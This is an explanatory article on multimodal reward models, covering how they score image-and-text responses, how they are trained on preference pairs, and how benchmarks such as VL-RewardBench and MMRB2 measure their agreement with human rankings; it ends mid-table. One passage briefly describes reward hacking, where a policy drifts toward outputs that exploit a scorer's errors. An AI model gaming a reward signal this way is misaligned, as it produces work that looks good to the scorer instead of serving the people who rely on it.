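# Checking whether a multimodal reward model scores responses sensibly: ranking tests, score plots and failure modes

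## What does a multimodal reward model do, and when are its scores sensible?

A reward model is trained to score or compare candidate responses as a stand-in for human preferences. It is multimodal if its input includes images or video as well as text, whether these come with the prompt or are the candidates themselves. Developers build reward models because training a generator (called the *policy*) can take many thousands of scores, and people cannot judge every output.

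InternLM, a Chinese open-model project, publishes an example with its reward model InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward. The input is a photograph of a car and a message from a would-be buyer asking about its advantages and weaknesses. One answer identifies the car as a Mercedes-Benz G-Class and discusses its off-road ability, resale value and high fuel consumption. Another identifies it as a Ferrari F8 Tributo and discusses its acceleration, exclusivity and upkeep. The Mercedes answer scores 5.76 and the Ferrari answer −2.84. Suppose a third answer names the Mercedes but leaves out the weaknesses, and scores 4.76.

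Anyone who has the photograph can tell at a glance whether that order is sensible. The text alone isn't enough, because both real answers are fluent, similar in length and built the same way, and each would suit a picture of the car it describes.

A multimodal reward model can also score images generated from a text prompt. In an example that comes with *ImageReward*, a scorer from Tsinghua University, the prompt is for a painting of an ocean with clouds and birds by day, and the four generated pictures score 0.58, 0.27, −1.41 and −2.03. A sensible ranking depends on both how well each picture matches the prompt and how good it is as a picture.

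These scores have no unit. Skywork, another Chinese developer, reports that its reward model gives 23.89 to a one-line multiple-choice answer about an image (23.76 with different code for the same attention calculation). That doesn't mean the answer is four times as good as the one about the Mercedes.

### From a photograph and an answer to one number

These are all pointwise reward models, which score each candidate without taking the others as input. Papers often call them discriminative. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build one, starting from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, meaning a language model that takes images as well as words. Such a model converts its input into a list of numbers for each position, called a hidden state, and revises these lists layer by layer. The language head then turns a hidden state into probabilities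 for the next word. Li, Wen and colleagues replace the language head with a linear layer, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products. The sum is a single score for the photograph, question and answer together.

Builders differ over which hidden state to read and how much of the backbone (everything below the head) to retrain. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, read the state at the last token of the response, the first position that can draw on all of it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, the source of the ocean example, used an older backbone, BLIP, and had to freeze some of its layers because the scorer otherwise overfitted quickly. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, freeze the whole backbone. On a 2-billion-parameter model they train only 2,048 weights, and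 on a 4-billion-parameter model they gained 5.8 points of accuracy by reading a layer some way below the top. The backbone evidently already contains much of what the head needs, but a head on a frozen backbone cannot reward a detail that is missing from the hidden states.

### Learning from pairs

The weights come from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, of which people preferred one (chosen) to the other (rejected). Nobody tells the model what either response deserves in absolute terms. Training relies instead on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how scores relate to choices. The probability P that people prefer the chosen response depends only on the margin m, which is its score minus the score of the rejected response:

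P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

This probability is 50% at a margin of 0, about 73% at a margin of 1, and about 88% at a margin of 2. The invented third answer about the car scores 1 point below the first, so the scores imply that about 73% of people would choose the first, fuller answer. The Ferrari answer scores 8.6 points below the first, which implies that 99.98% would choose the first.

The training loss for a pair is −log P, which is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.31 at 1, 0.69 at 0, and 1.31 at −1, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. The gradient that widens the margin is proportional to 1 − P, so it is about six times as large at a margin of −1 as at 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

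Adding 10 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the margins between them, so the loss doesn't change either. Training therefore doesn't determine each prompt's zero point, and scores from different prompts may not be comparable.

A Bradley-Terry-style objective also never entirely stops pushing a pair's scores apart, however well ordered the pair is. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Think Before You Score* when they trained a scorer for generated and edited images with such an objective. Scores of preferred images kept rising and scores of rejected ones kept falling, even after the order was right. They switched to an objective that stops rewarding a wider margin once the margin passes a set threshold.

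The 73% figure assumes that the raw margin goes into the formula, but some developers rescale it first. Li, Fan and colleagues multiply it by 0.1, so a margin of 1 implies only 52.5%. The scorer in *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphic designs, learns its multiplier during training.

### When there are many candidates to score

A pairwise reward model takes two candidates together and returns a preference. A judge is a general multimodal language model prompted to compare or grade candidates, usually in words. Some developers also train reward models to give written judgments. *MSRL* (2026) describes models that write out their reasoning and then a single letter, A or B, for the better response. Models that write out their judgments can also score a single answer. *UnifiedReward 7b* has a sample prompt for scoring one answer out of 100, with reasons.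 The scorer that Bai and colleagues built writes a checklist for the particular image, marks each item yes or no, and then gives a number. There are also hybrids, which *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) calls "semi-scalar".

As the group grows, comparing every pair of candidates takes increasingly more computation than scoring each one separately. For 16 candidates, a pointwise model needs 16 passes, where a pass is one run of the input through the network. Comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders to cancel any advantage of coming first. If only the winner matters, a knockout needs just 15 comparisons, but one bad verdict can eliminate the best candidate. A judge also generates each verdict word by word, which a pointwise model doesn't need to do.

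That extra work can improve accuracy. Li, Fan and colleagues compared the two formats on the same 32-billion-parameter backbone. On a benchmark of multimodal preference pairs, the backbone reached 64.6% as a judge and 59.9% with their linear head.

Pointwise scoring is wasteful because the same image or video goes through the backbone again for every candidate response. Yang and colleagues instead put the prompt and all the candidates into one long sequence and read off a score at the end of each response. With four candidates, this cut the time by a factor of up to 3.9 for video but only about 2 for images, where the responses make up more of the input. However, the scores are no longer independent. The hidden states of the fourth response depend on the three before it, so its score can change with the content and order of the other responses. Yang and colleagues shuffle the order during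 training to discourage a bias towards any position.

### Whose preferences?

A reward model's scores are sensible when they agree with intended preferences. These are the rankings that the people responsible for the system would endorse after looking carefully at the image and the candidate responses, with the system's purpose in mind. A dataset records only the choices that particular annotators made under particular instructions.

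In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators picked the same image from a pair 65.3% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 71.2% of the time. A model that perfectly reproduced one annotator's labels would therefore disagree with another annotator on about a third of the pairs.

Some of this disagreement is presumably carelessness, but some arises because the question was underspecified. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attaches a written criterion to each pair of responses, because the better response can change with the criterion, and it allows ties. Three annotators labelled every item, and the team then discarded 23% of the items for invalid criteria and a further 15% for conflicting preferences. This makes the test cleaner but removes many of the contestable cases, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model judges them.

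Other teams keep the disagreement. *TASTE* weights each training pair by how much its panel of designers agreed. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaces the single score with a distribution. For one contested text response, 100 draws from that distribution fell into several separate clusters, while a conventional scorer gave one point. The paper calls this "multimodal", in the statistical sense of having several peaks. This is a single example, and the clusters don't necessarily match real groups of people.

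Recorded preferences can form cycles, with A preferred over B, B over C and C over A. If each response gets a single score, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Yang and colleagues found such cycles in a set of about 94,000 human judgements of answers to questions about videos. To get a consistent ranking, they removed preferences until no cycles remained, which reduced the 57,998 aggregated preferences to 45,036. The ranking that a reward model has to match on their benchmark is therefore partly a product of this filtering.

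In some datasets, the label doesn't record a human choice between two answers. For example, Li, Wen and colleagues use POVID, where the rejected answers are standard answers with hallucinations inserted on purpose.

### Averages, winners and differences

A reward model's scores can be used to compare systems, choose among candidate responses or train a policy, and a model good enough for one of these uses can be useless for another.

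Comparing systems requires correct average scores. Xu and colleagues averaged scores over 1,000 images from each of six image generators and ranked the generators in the same order as human evaluators did. Yet the same scorer agrees with the human choice in only about 65% of individual pairs. Errors on single images can cancel over a large sample if they affect all the systems equally. If the scorer overrates one generator's glossy style, a larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The averages also depend on the prompts. The same scorer ranked DALL-E 2 third on prompts from real users but first on captions from a standard image dataset.

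In best-of-N selection, a policy generates N candidates for a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues did this with 64 images at a time. The order of the other 63 doesn't affect the result, but a single bad image with an inflated score can spoil it, because the system picks one image rather than averaging over many.

Training needs useful score differences among all the responses in a group. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy produces several responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. The four ocean paintings have a mean of −0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10, so their advantages would be +1.12, +0.83, −0.69 and −1.26.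 Multiplying all four scores by ten would leave the advantages unchanged. Four nearly identical paintings whose scores differed by hundredths would get advantages just as large, so if those differences were noise, the policy would be training on noise. If all four scores were equal, the policy would learn nothing from the group.

The practical effect of the spread of scores is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. Bai and colleagues trained two image-editing policies, one with their own scorer and one with another. By step 300, the spread within groups had fallen by 14.9% with their scorer and by 50.5% with the other, but the two policies ended up performing almost equally well on editing benchmarks (4.52 against 4.51 on one of them).

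Yang and colleagues found a larger effect from scoring candidates jointly. Their policy's win rate on open-ended image questions rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with the joint scorer, and to 55.8% with a pointwise one. They attribute the larger gain to comparing candidates directly. But in a separate test with equal training data, the joint design was also more accurate on benchmarks, so accuracy may explain part of the gain.

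Another reason training is the most demanding use is that the policy changes in response to the scores and can drift towards outputs that exploit the scorer's errors. This is known as reward hacking.

### Order, size and reasons

In the car example, the Mercedes answer scores higher than the Ferrari answer, which is the right order if the photograph shows a G-Class. The gap between the two scores is 8.6 points. On the plain Bradley-Terry reading, this means people would prefer the Ferrari answer about once in 5,400 such choices. That is a much stronger claim than the order alone, and it can be wildly overconfident even when the order is right.

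A correct order doesn't show that the model scored the answers for the right reasons. The Mercedes answer opens by stating flatly what the car in the image is, while the Ferrari answer opens with "it appears to be". A reward model that had learned to score confident openings higher could produce the same order, perhaps even the same gap, with the photograph blanked out, and the two scores wouldn't reveal this. Replacing the photograph with one of a Ferrari would reveal it, because a model that scores the match between image and answer should reverse the order, while one that scores the phrasing will leave it unchanged.

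## How is agreement with human rankings measured?

The usual way to test order is to score both responses in each preference pair with the reward model and calculate the share of pairs in which the human-preferred response scores higher. This share is the pairwise accuracy, and random guessing gives 50%. The size of the margin between the two scores doesn't matter, so a pair that the model gets right by 0.01 counts as much as the two car answers, which are 8.6 points apart.

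Most test sets mix several kinds of task. Overall accuracy weights every pair equally, while macro-average accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in each category, so a small category counts as much as a large one. The two measures can rank the same models differently. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2025) trained several kinds of reward model on the same data and tested them on Multimodal RewardBench, a set of about 5,000 preference pairs. A pointwise model had higher overall accuracy than a model that writes out its reasoning (70.0% against 68.3%), but the reasoning model had the higher macro average (72.5% against 64.5%). Nearly all of the macro-average gap comes from the safety and bias category, where the pointwise model scored 42.9% and the reasoning model 95.7%. For choosing a safety scorer, accuracy in that category is more useful than either average.

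An accuracy far below 50% usually means that something other than poor judgement is wrong, because a judge that guessed at random would still get about half the pairs right. When Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic, a judge trained only on images, on pairs of answers about videos, its macro average was 14.7%, with 1.4% on safety. They attributed this to the lack of video in its training, but a more likely cause is that unusable or tied verdicts counted as errors.

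### When every pair has to be right

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced a stricter measure, Acc+, in *MM-RLHF*, a dataset of human-ranked answers to questions about images and videos. Acc+ is the share of prompts for which the model orders every pair of responses correctly. If the model has an independent 80% chance of getting each pair right, its chance of getting every pair right is 51% for a prompt with three pairs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 26% for a prompt with six.

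Pairs from the same prompt aren't independent. A pointwise model that scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C, so random scores order three responses correctly one time in six, rather than the one in eight expected if the pairs were independent. Errors also tend to cluster on difficult prompts. The best scoring head in *BaseReward* ranked 92.9% of pairs correctly in the *MM-RLHF* test and had an Acc+ of 80.4%.

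That test has 170 pairs. Most of the Acc+ values *BaseReward* reports for it are multiples of 1/46, which suggests that the pairs come from about 46 prompts and that each prompt accounts for 2.2 points. Changing one mathematical function in the scoring head raised Acc+ from 76.1% to 80.4%, which would be a gain of two prompts.

### Rankings of more than two responses

If people have ranked all the responses to a prompt, Kendall's tau measures how well the model's ranking matches theirs. Let C be the number of pairs that the model and the people put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties,

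tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for random scores. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so it adds no information to pairwise accuracy. Top-1 accuracy, also called best-of-N accuracy, is the share of prompts for which the model gives its highest score to the response that people ranked first. It does add information to pairwise accuracy. Guessing gives 25% with four responses and 12.5% with eight.

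Eight responses make 28 pairs. If a model reproduces the human ranking but swaps the top two responses, it gets 27 pairs right and one wrong, so tau is 26/28, or about 0.93. Yet a system that keeps the highest-scored response will keep the wrong one. If another model puts the best response first and the other seven in reverse order, it gets 7 pairs right and 21 wrong, for a tau of −0.5, but it selects the right response. This second model would be fine for best-of-N selection but terrible for GRPO. Top-1 accuracy is also incomplete, because it treats choosing the second-best response as no better than choosing the worst.

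Yang and colleagues built MR²Bench because the existing multimodal tests contained only pairs of answers. The image half has 240 prompts from real users, split equally among visual question answering, visual reasoning and safety. Eight models answered each prompt, from GPT-5 down to the much weaker LLaVA-7B, and annotators ranked all eight answers from best to worst. The main scores use four of the eight answers, drawn at random for each prompt.

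As a judge, GPT-5 picked the best of the four images' answers 87.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next with 72.9%, and the joint scorer that Yang and colleagues trained reached 62.5%. GPT-5 also wrote one of the eight answers to each prompt, so a bias toward its own style could have inflated its result if annotators often ranked its answers first.

On the video half, no scorer got much above 52%. The labels may be partly responsible. The rankings are based on roughly 94,000 judgements of answers by 19 models to 497 questions. Each question has 171 possible pairs of answers, so each pair received only about 1.1 judgements on average. Removing cycles left about 91 preferences per question to rank the 19 answers, so a single careless judgement can easily change an answer's rank.

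Yang and colleagues also give three measures side by side for the video half, again with four answers per question:

| Scorer | Top-1 accuracy | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scorer by Yang and colleagues | 50.7% | 77.4% | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge | 49.9% | 77.8% | 0.592 |
| InternLM's reward model | 48.7% | 74.0% | 0.491 |
| Skywork's reward model | 46.7% | 74.4% | 0.499 |
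| R1-Reward, a trained judge | 44.8% | 68.4% | 0.496 |

The joint scorer is ahead of Qwen3-VL-32B on top-1 accuracy but behind it on the other two measures. The order of InternLM's and Skywork's models also reverses between top-1 accuracy and the other two measures. These gaps are small. A difference of 0.8 points in top-1 accuracy is four questions out of 495.

R1-Reward's numbers are odder, because a pairwise accuracy of 68.4% should mean a tau of about 0.37, but its tau is 0.496, higher than that of InternLM's model. Ties are probably the reason. Yang and colleagues ranked the four answers by running all six pairwise comparisons and counting wins, so answers can tie if a judge's preferences form a cycle. The discrepancy would arise if the accuracy figure counted such ties as errors and the tau formula penalized them less. In that case, whether R1-Reward is well behind InternLM's model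 or slightly ahead of it depends on how ties are counted.

### Ties

Pointwise models almost never give two responses exactly the same score, but judges that grade on a short scale often do. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) measured this in *Ties Matter* for automatic scorers of machine translation, a text-only task. Two scorers trained to output a decimal number gave tied scores to at most 1.3% of pairs, while GPT-4, prompted for a grade, did so for 47% to 70%. Human experts also gave tied scores to 42% to 53% of pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

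In their worked example, six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so six of the 15 pairs are ties. Scorer A gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and its only mistake is to swap the last two. Scorer B gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it assigns different scores to the four translations that humans scored equally. If the test drops the human ties, A gets 89% of the pairs right and B gets 100%. If the test includes them and counts a correctly predicted tie as a right answer, A rises to 93% and B falls to 60%.

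Deutsch and colleagues recommend counting correct ties as agreement. Because this alone would be unfair to scorers that never output a tie, they add a calibration step that treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen to give the best agreement. The same step would work for a reward model, with responses counted as equally good when their scores differ by less than the threshold. The threshold should be chosen using pairs outside the test, or the test will overstate the model's agreement with human rankings.

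An average of tau over many prompts can be gamed. If a scorer gives every response to a prompt the same score, the common versions of tau are undefined for that prompt, and it is usually left out of the average. In one case, rounding a scorer's outputs into a few broad buckets raised its average correlation by a large margin because the difficult prompts dropped out. An average tau should therefore be reported with the number of prompts it includes.

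### Judging each pair in both orders

Presentation order can't affect a pointwise model, but a judge reads the responses one after the other and may favour a position, often the first.

Suppose a judge decides 60% of pairs correctly, based on their content, and picks whichever response comes first in the other 40%. It scores 100% if the test always presents the chosen response first, and 60% if the test always presents it second. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts gives 80%, while counting a pair as correct only when both verdicts are right gives 60%. The last two figures are both worth publishing, because the gap between them depends on how often the verdict changes with the order.

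Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a test that includes generated images, present every pair of responses to each judge in both orders and average the results. This is a sound way to stop a position preference from raising the score. However, they keep the two verdicts "as independent data points" and count the larger sample as an advantage, which is a mistake because both verdicts come from the same judge and concern the same responses and human label. If the judge always picks the same response in both orders, the second verdict adds nothing, and a standard error based on 2,000 verdicts from 1,000 pairs should be about 1.4 times as large.

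The estimated standard error can also be too large. A judge that always picks the first response gets exactly one of its two verdicts right on every pair, so its 50% accuracy has no sampling error. Averaging the two verdicts for each pair, then computing the standard error across pairs, gives the correct standard error in both cases.

Swapping the order of the two responses is also useful for making labels. *DT2IT-MRM* has several judges relabel doubtful training pairs, with each judge seeing a pair in both orders. It then pools the votes and discards the pair if they tie.

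Besides the order of the answers, the number shown at once can change a judge's result. The judges in MR²Bench compared each pair of answers once, which makes six comparisons for four answers. Yang and colleagues also tried showing all four answers together and asking for the best. On the image prompts, R1-Reward's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-VL-32B's rose from 60.8% to 67.5% and GPT-5's barely changed. Accuracy measured with one procedure may therefore not carry over to a system that uses another.

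### How far chance can move the result

A different sample of test pairs would have given a somewhat different accuracy. If the accuracy is p on n independent pairs, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. At an accuracy of 75%, this is 6.5 points either way for 170 pairs and 2.7 points for 1,000. Scores for single categories are shakier still. Each category in the image half of MR²Bench has 80 prompts, so a top-1 accuracy of 55% there has an interval of about 11 points either way.

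An interval of 6.5 points either way is too narrow for the *MM-RLHF* test, because many of its 170 pairs share a prompt. If the reward model ranked either all or none of the pairs from each prompt correctly, the test would have only about 46 independent observations, and the interval would be 12.5 points either way. The real figure is presumably between the two.

A clustered standard error accounts for this. Each pair scores 1 if the model got it right and 0 if not. Each prompt's total is the sum, over its pairs, of the score minus the overall accuracy. Squaring each prompt's total, adding the squares, taking the square root and dividing by the number of pairs gives the standard error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula.

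Another option is to draw whole prompts at random, with replacement, many times and see how much the accuracy varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which concerns text, resamples whole questions this way because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. It also cites work by Messing that found the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

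Comparing two reward models on the same pairs calls for a different calculation, based on the pairs that only one of them got right. Pairs that both got right or both got wrong can't show which model is better. Suppose model A gets 77% of 1,000 pairs right and model B gets 75%. Treating these as results from two separate samples ignores the shared pairs and gives a difference of 2 points, plus or minus 3.7, which appears too small to distinguish from chance.

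Suppose A alone was right on 50 pairs and B alone on 30. If the models were equally good, these 80 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The interval for the difference shrinks to about 1.8 points either way, which excludes zero. If A alone had been right on 190 pairs and B alone on 170, the difference would still be 2 points, but the interval would be 3.7 points either way, which includes zero, so the comparison wouldn't show which model is better. Both cases give the same two accuracies, so you can't tell them apart from the accuracies alone.

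A paired test compares two models on the same items, and it gains precision when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish, for each pair of models, the difference in scores, its standard error and the correlation between the scores. Where several response pairs share a prompt, the comparison has to be clustered by prompt as well as paired.

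### Wrong labels and missing pairs

A larger test reduces sampling error but does nothing about wrong labels. Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random. The model agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose a reward model's true accuracy on pairs of responses is 90%, 5% of the human labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. The model and the label are both right on 85.5% of pairs and both wrong on 0.5%, so the measured accuracy is 86%. A perfect model would score 95%. Measured differences in accuracy between models are also a tenth smaller than the true differences.

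The formula assumes that the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors. A model trained on choices by the same annotators may have learned their mistakes. If it matched every label, including the wrong ones, it would score 100% on this test with a true accuracy of 95%.

Annotators' error rate is hard to measure, but their agreement with each other gives a rough estimate if we make the generous assumption that every pair has one right answer and all pairs are equally difficult. The 65.3% agreement in the ImageReward data would then mean that each annotator is right about 78% of the time. A perfect model would score only about 78% against one annotator's labels and about 87% against the majority of three.

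Hu and colleagues report 95.6% agreement between annotators, excluding ties, after removing the pairs that annotators found hard to agree on. This figure describes how clear the remaining pairs are, so the share of wrong labels could be higher or lower than the 4.4% disagreement rate.

To get that clarity, they dropped pairs whose three ratings were far apart, pairs with an average rating near the middle of the scale, and pairs whose majority vote was a tie. About half of the pairs were left. This filtering makes sense for a test that needs a right answer for every pair, but the resulting accuracy applies only to clear pairs. For example, a model might get 90% of clear pairs right and agree with the majority on 60% of contested ones. If 40% of the pairs in ordinary use are contested, its accuracy is 78% in ordinary use and 90% on the filtered test.

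*MM-RLHF* avoids discarding ties by changing the responses. If several answers were equally bad, annotators wrote a correct one, and if several were equally good, they inserted errors to create a worse one. Each such prompt then has a clearly preferred answer, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than the mistakes models make on their own.

With either method, the test can't show how a reward model behaves when two responses are about equally good. It doesn't reward a model for giving them nearly equal scores or penalize it for separating them by five points, although a policy would train on that gap. Keeping the human ties as a separate set would make this behavior measurable. With a minimum margin in place, Deutsch and colleagues suggest two figures: the share of the scorer's ties that people also called ties, and the share of human ties that the scorer found. Pairs on which annotators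 strongly disagree need another separate set, because a split vote can mean that each response suits different people, and equal scores aren't obviously right for those pairs.

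## How well do current models agree with human preferences?

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, prompted as a judge, picked the human-preferred response in 74% to 80% of pairs on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), depending on the task. Such scores depend heavily on how the test's designers chose the pairs. On a 2024 test, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67% on pairs selected for difficulty, while Gemini models scored over 95% on randomly drawn pairs for the same kinds of task.

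### Tests of written answers about images

For the 2024 test, *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had four small vision-language models judge a large pool of existing preference pairs, and kept the pairs that all four got wrong. The models could have failed on a pair because it was difficult or because its label was wrong, so people checked these 3,785 pairs and kept 932. Another 318 pairs, on mathematics and academic knowledge, didn't go through the small models. GPT-4o drafted their labels, and people checked them.

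This filter visibly affects the results. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four small models, got only 19.1% of the hallucination pairs right, far below chance. We can't infer much from this score about how it would do on ordinary pairs, because the designers had selected pairs that it got wrong.

The filter also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that judges struggle more with basic perception than with reasoning. Li, Wei and colleagues cite error rates above 67% for recognizing what is in an image, compared with 41.8% for reasoning. But only the perception pairs went through the filter, which could produce this difference by itself.

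VL-RewardBench is best for comparing how well strong models catch visual mistakes that small models miss. About 60% of its pairs concern hallucinations. In October 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues reported that their 32-billion-parameter model, with a head trained only to prefer real captions to altered ones, beat GPT-4o on it by 6.6 points. The same model only matched GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench, a broader test.

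*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of answers covering general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. Paid experts checked most of the long answers. For knowledge and mathematics, a single model wrote ten answers to each question, and each pair combines a correct answer with an incorrect one, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The short visual questions came with known answers, so those pairs mostly test whether the judge can answer the question itself.

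The safety category is narrower than its name suggests. The public release leaves out 500 pairs about hateful memes for licensing reasons. The remaining 508 pairs contain questions such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the preferred answer is that this is unclear. A model that always favoured "unclear" would score 100%. The wide gap between the two *BaseReward* models in this category may come mainly from how often each favours "unclear" answers.

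MM-RLHF-RewardBench, from February 2025, is much smaller. Zhang, Yu and colleagues drew ten examples at random from each category of their own dataset, which gave 170 pairs. The percentages published for each category imply that only 25 of these pairs involve video, so each one accounts for 4 percentage points of a model's video accuracy.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, compared judges and 7-billion-parameter reward models on all three tests in April 2026. These are some of the overall accuracies:

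| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 65.8% | 70.8% | 58.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a judge | 66.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% |
| Skywork's reward model | 73.0% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| InternLM's reward model | 66.2% | 66.6% | 71.2% |
| Reward model by Zhang, Yu and colleagues | 50.2% | 67.1% | 82.3% |
| Reward model by Chen and colleagues | 73.1% | 69.0% | 85.3% |

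The ranking changes from test to test. The reward model by Zhang, Yu and colleagues does well on the test drawn from its own training dataset, but is at chance on VL-RewardBench. The model by Chen and colleagues has the highest score on two of the tests, but it may have had a similar advantage. Its training data came from seven datasets, including four of the five behind VL-RewardBench's general and hallucination pairs and the one behind MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Unless the team removed the test pairs, some of the model's lead could come from training on them. It also leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only five pairs in the last column.

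Some newer scores are higher. In March 2026, *Rationale Matters* reported 75.2% on VL-RewardBench for a judge trained to write its own evaluation criteria, 1.4 points ahead of UnifiedReward-Think. That implies a score of 73.8% for UnifiedReward-Think, but Chen and colleagues reported 71.5%. This 2.3-point gap between the two papers is larger than the claimed improvement. On Multimodal RewardBench, the best score rose from 72.0% in February 2025 to at least 82.4% in April 2026, when Yang and colleagues reported that figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

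### How MMRB2 was built

MMRB2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, interleaved generation, and multimodal reasoning. In interleaved generation, the model produces text and images in sequence, as in an illustrated story. In multimodal reasoning, the model solves a visual problem and may include sketches or other images as intermediate steps.

Hu and colleagues took prompts from 21 sources, including new ones for practical jobs such as combining several photographs. They used only the test portions of existing benchmarks, to reduce the risk that models had trained on them. Between 7 and 11 systems responded to each prompt. The image generators ranged from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The team added agents that could run code and call image tools for interleaved generation and reasoning, where even strong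 models often failed.

Nine judge models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models with as few as 4 billion parameters, then compared the responses for the three generation tasks. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, which gave 18 verdicts per pair. The team discarded a pair if at least 90% of its verdicts (17 or more) agreed.

Three annotators compared the responses in each remaining pair without knowing which model produced them. They rated 5,900 pairs, and about half passed the team's filter for clear agreement.

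For the reasoning task, annotators assessed responses individually, and the team used these assessments to build pairs. The preferred response has the right final answer and reasoning that all three annotators accepted. The rejected response either has a wrong answer or reaches the right one through reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed. The rejected answer is wrong in about two-thirds of these pairs, so a judge that can solve the problem has a large advantage.

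### What removing easy pairs does to the scores

Suppose the nine judges nearly agree on 60% of the pairs. One of them, say GPT-5, is right on 95% of those, while a judge outside the nine is right on 90%. On the other 40% of pairs, both are right 70% of the time. Over all the pairs, GPT-5 would score 85% and the outsider 82%. After the filter removes the 60% on which the nine nearly agree, both would score 70%.

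The filter lowers every model's accuracy, and it can also bias the comparison against the models used as judges for the filtering. It removes pairs on which those judges agreed, so a model outside the group that sometimes disagreed with them loses less accuracy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can introduce bias, but argue that the variety of judges and the 90% threshold limit it.

Gemini 3 Pro wasn't among the nine, but the filter probably doesn't explain much of its lead. Gemini 3 Pro is ahead of GPT-5 by 1.1 to 3.9 points on the three filtered tasks, and by 9.3 points on reasoning, where the team describes no such filter.

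A more serious problem is that the filter ran before human labels were collected, so it discarded pairs the judges all got wrong along with pairs they all got right. If all nine preferred a glossy picture that people would have rejected, the pair never reached an annotator. MMRB2 therefore can't be used to measure how often judges share a mistake, which a developer would want to know before replacing people with model judges.

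The filter may also have let some easy pairs through. If two of the nine judges always picked whichever response came first, their four verdicts would split evenly. Even if the other seven judges agreed completely, only 16 of the 18 verdicts (89%) would match, and the filter would keep the pair. Two of the small judges, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged about 51% on the final test, so their verdicts could plausibly have been erratic.

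### Results on MMRB2

These are the results for six of the judges that Hu and colleagues tested, as of January 2026:

| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
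| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.7% | 51.0% | 51.3% | 48.8% | 50.7% |

The judges' accuracy varies most on reasoning tasks. GPT-4o, which many existing benchmarks use as their evaluator, scores close to chance on them. Part of the difficulty is that judges tend to favour responses that contain images, whether or not people preferred them.

Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, so models of late 2026 may score higher than its 76.3%. *MJ1* (March 2026) claimed the best result on MMRB2 with a trained judge that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, in a comparison that included Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%.

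Hu and colleagues compare these results with human agreement of over 90%. But the 95.6% agreement on the generation tasks covers only pairs that had passed the agreement filter, so a new annotator who had no part in the selection would probably match the labels less often. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and a typical person may therefore be smaller than the roughly 20 points the published figures suggest.

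### Two images from the same generator

In about 57% of MMRB2's pairs, both responses come from the same model. On the generation tasks, the leading judges all did worse on these than on pairs from different models:

| Task | Judge | Same generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|---|
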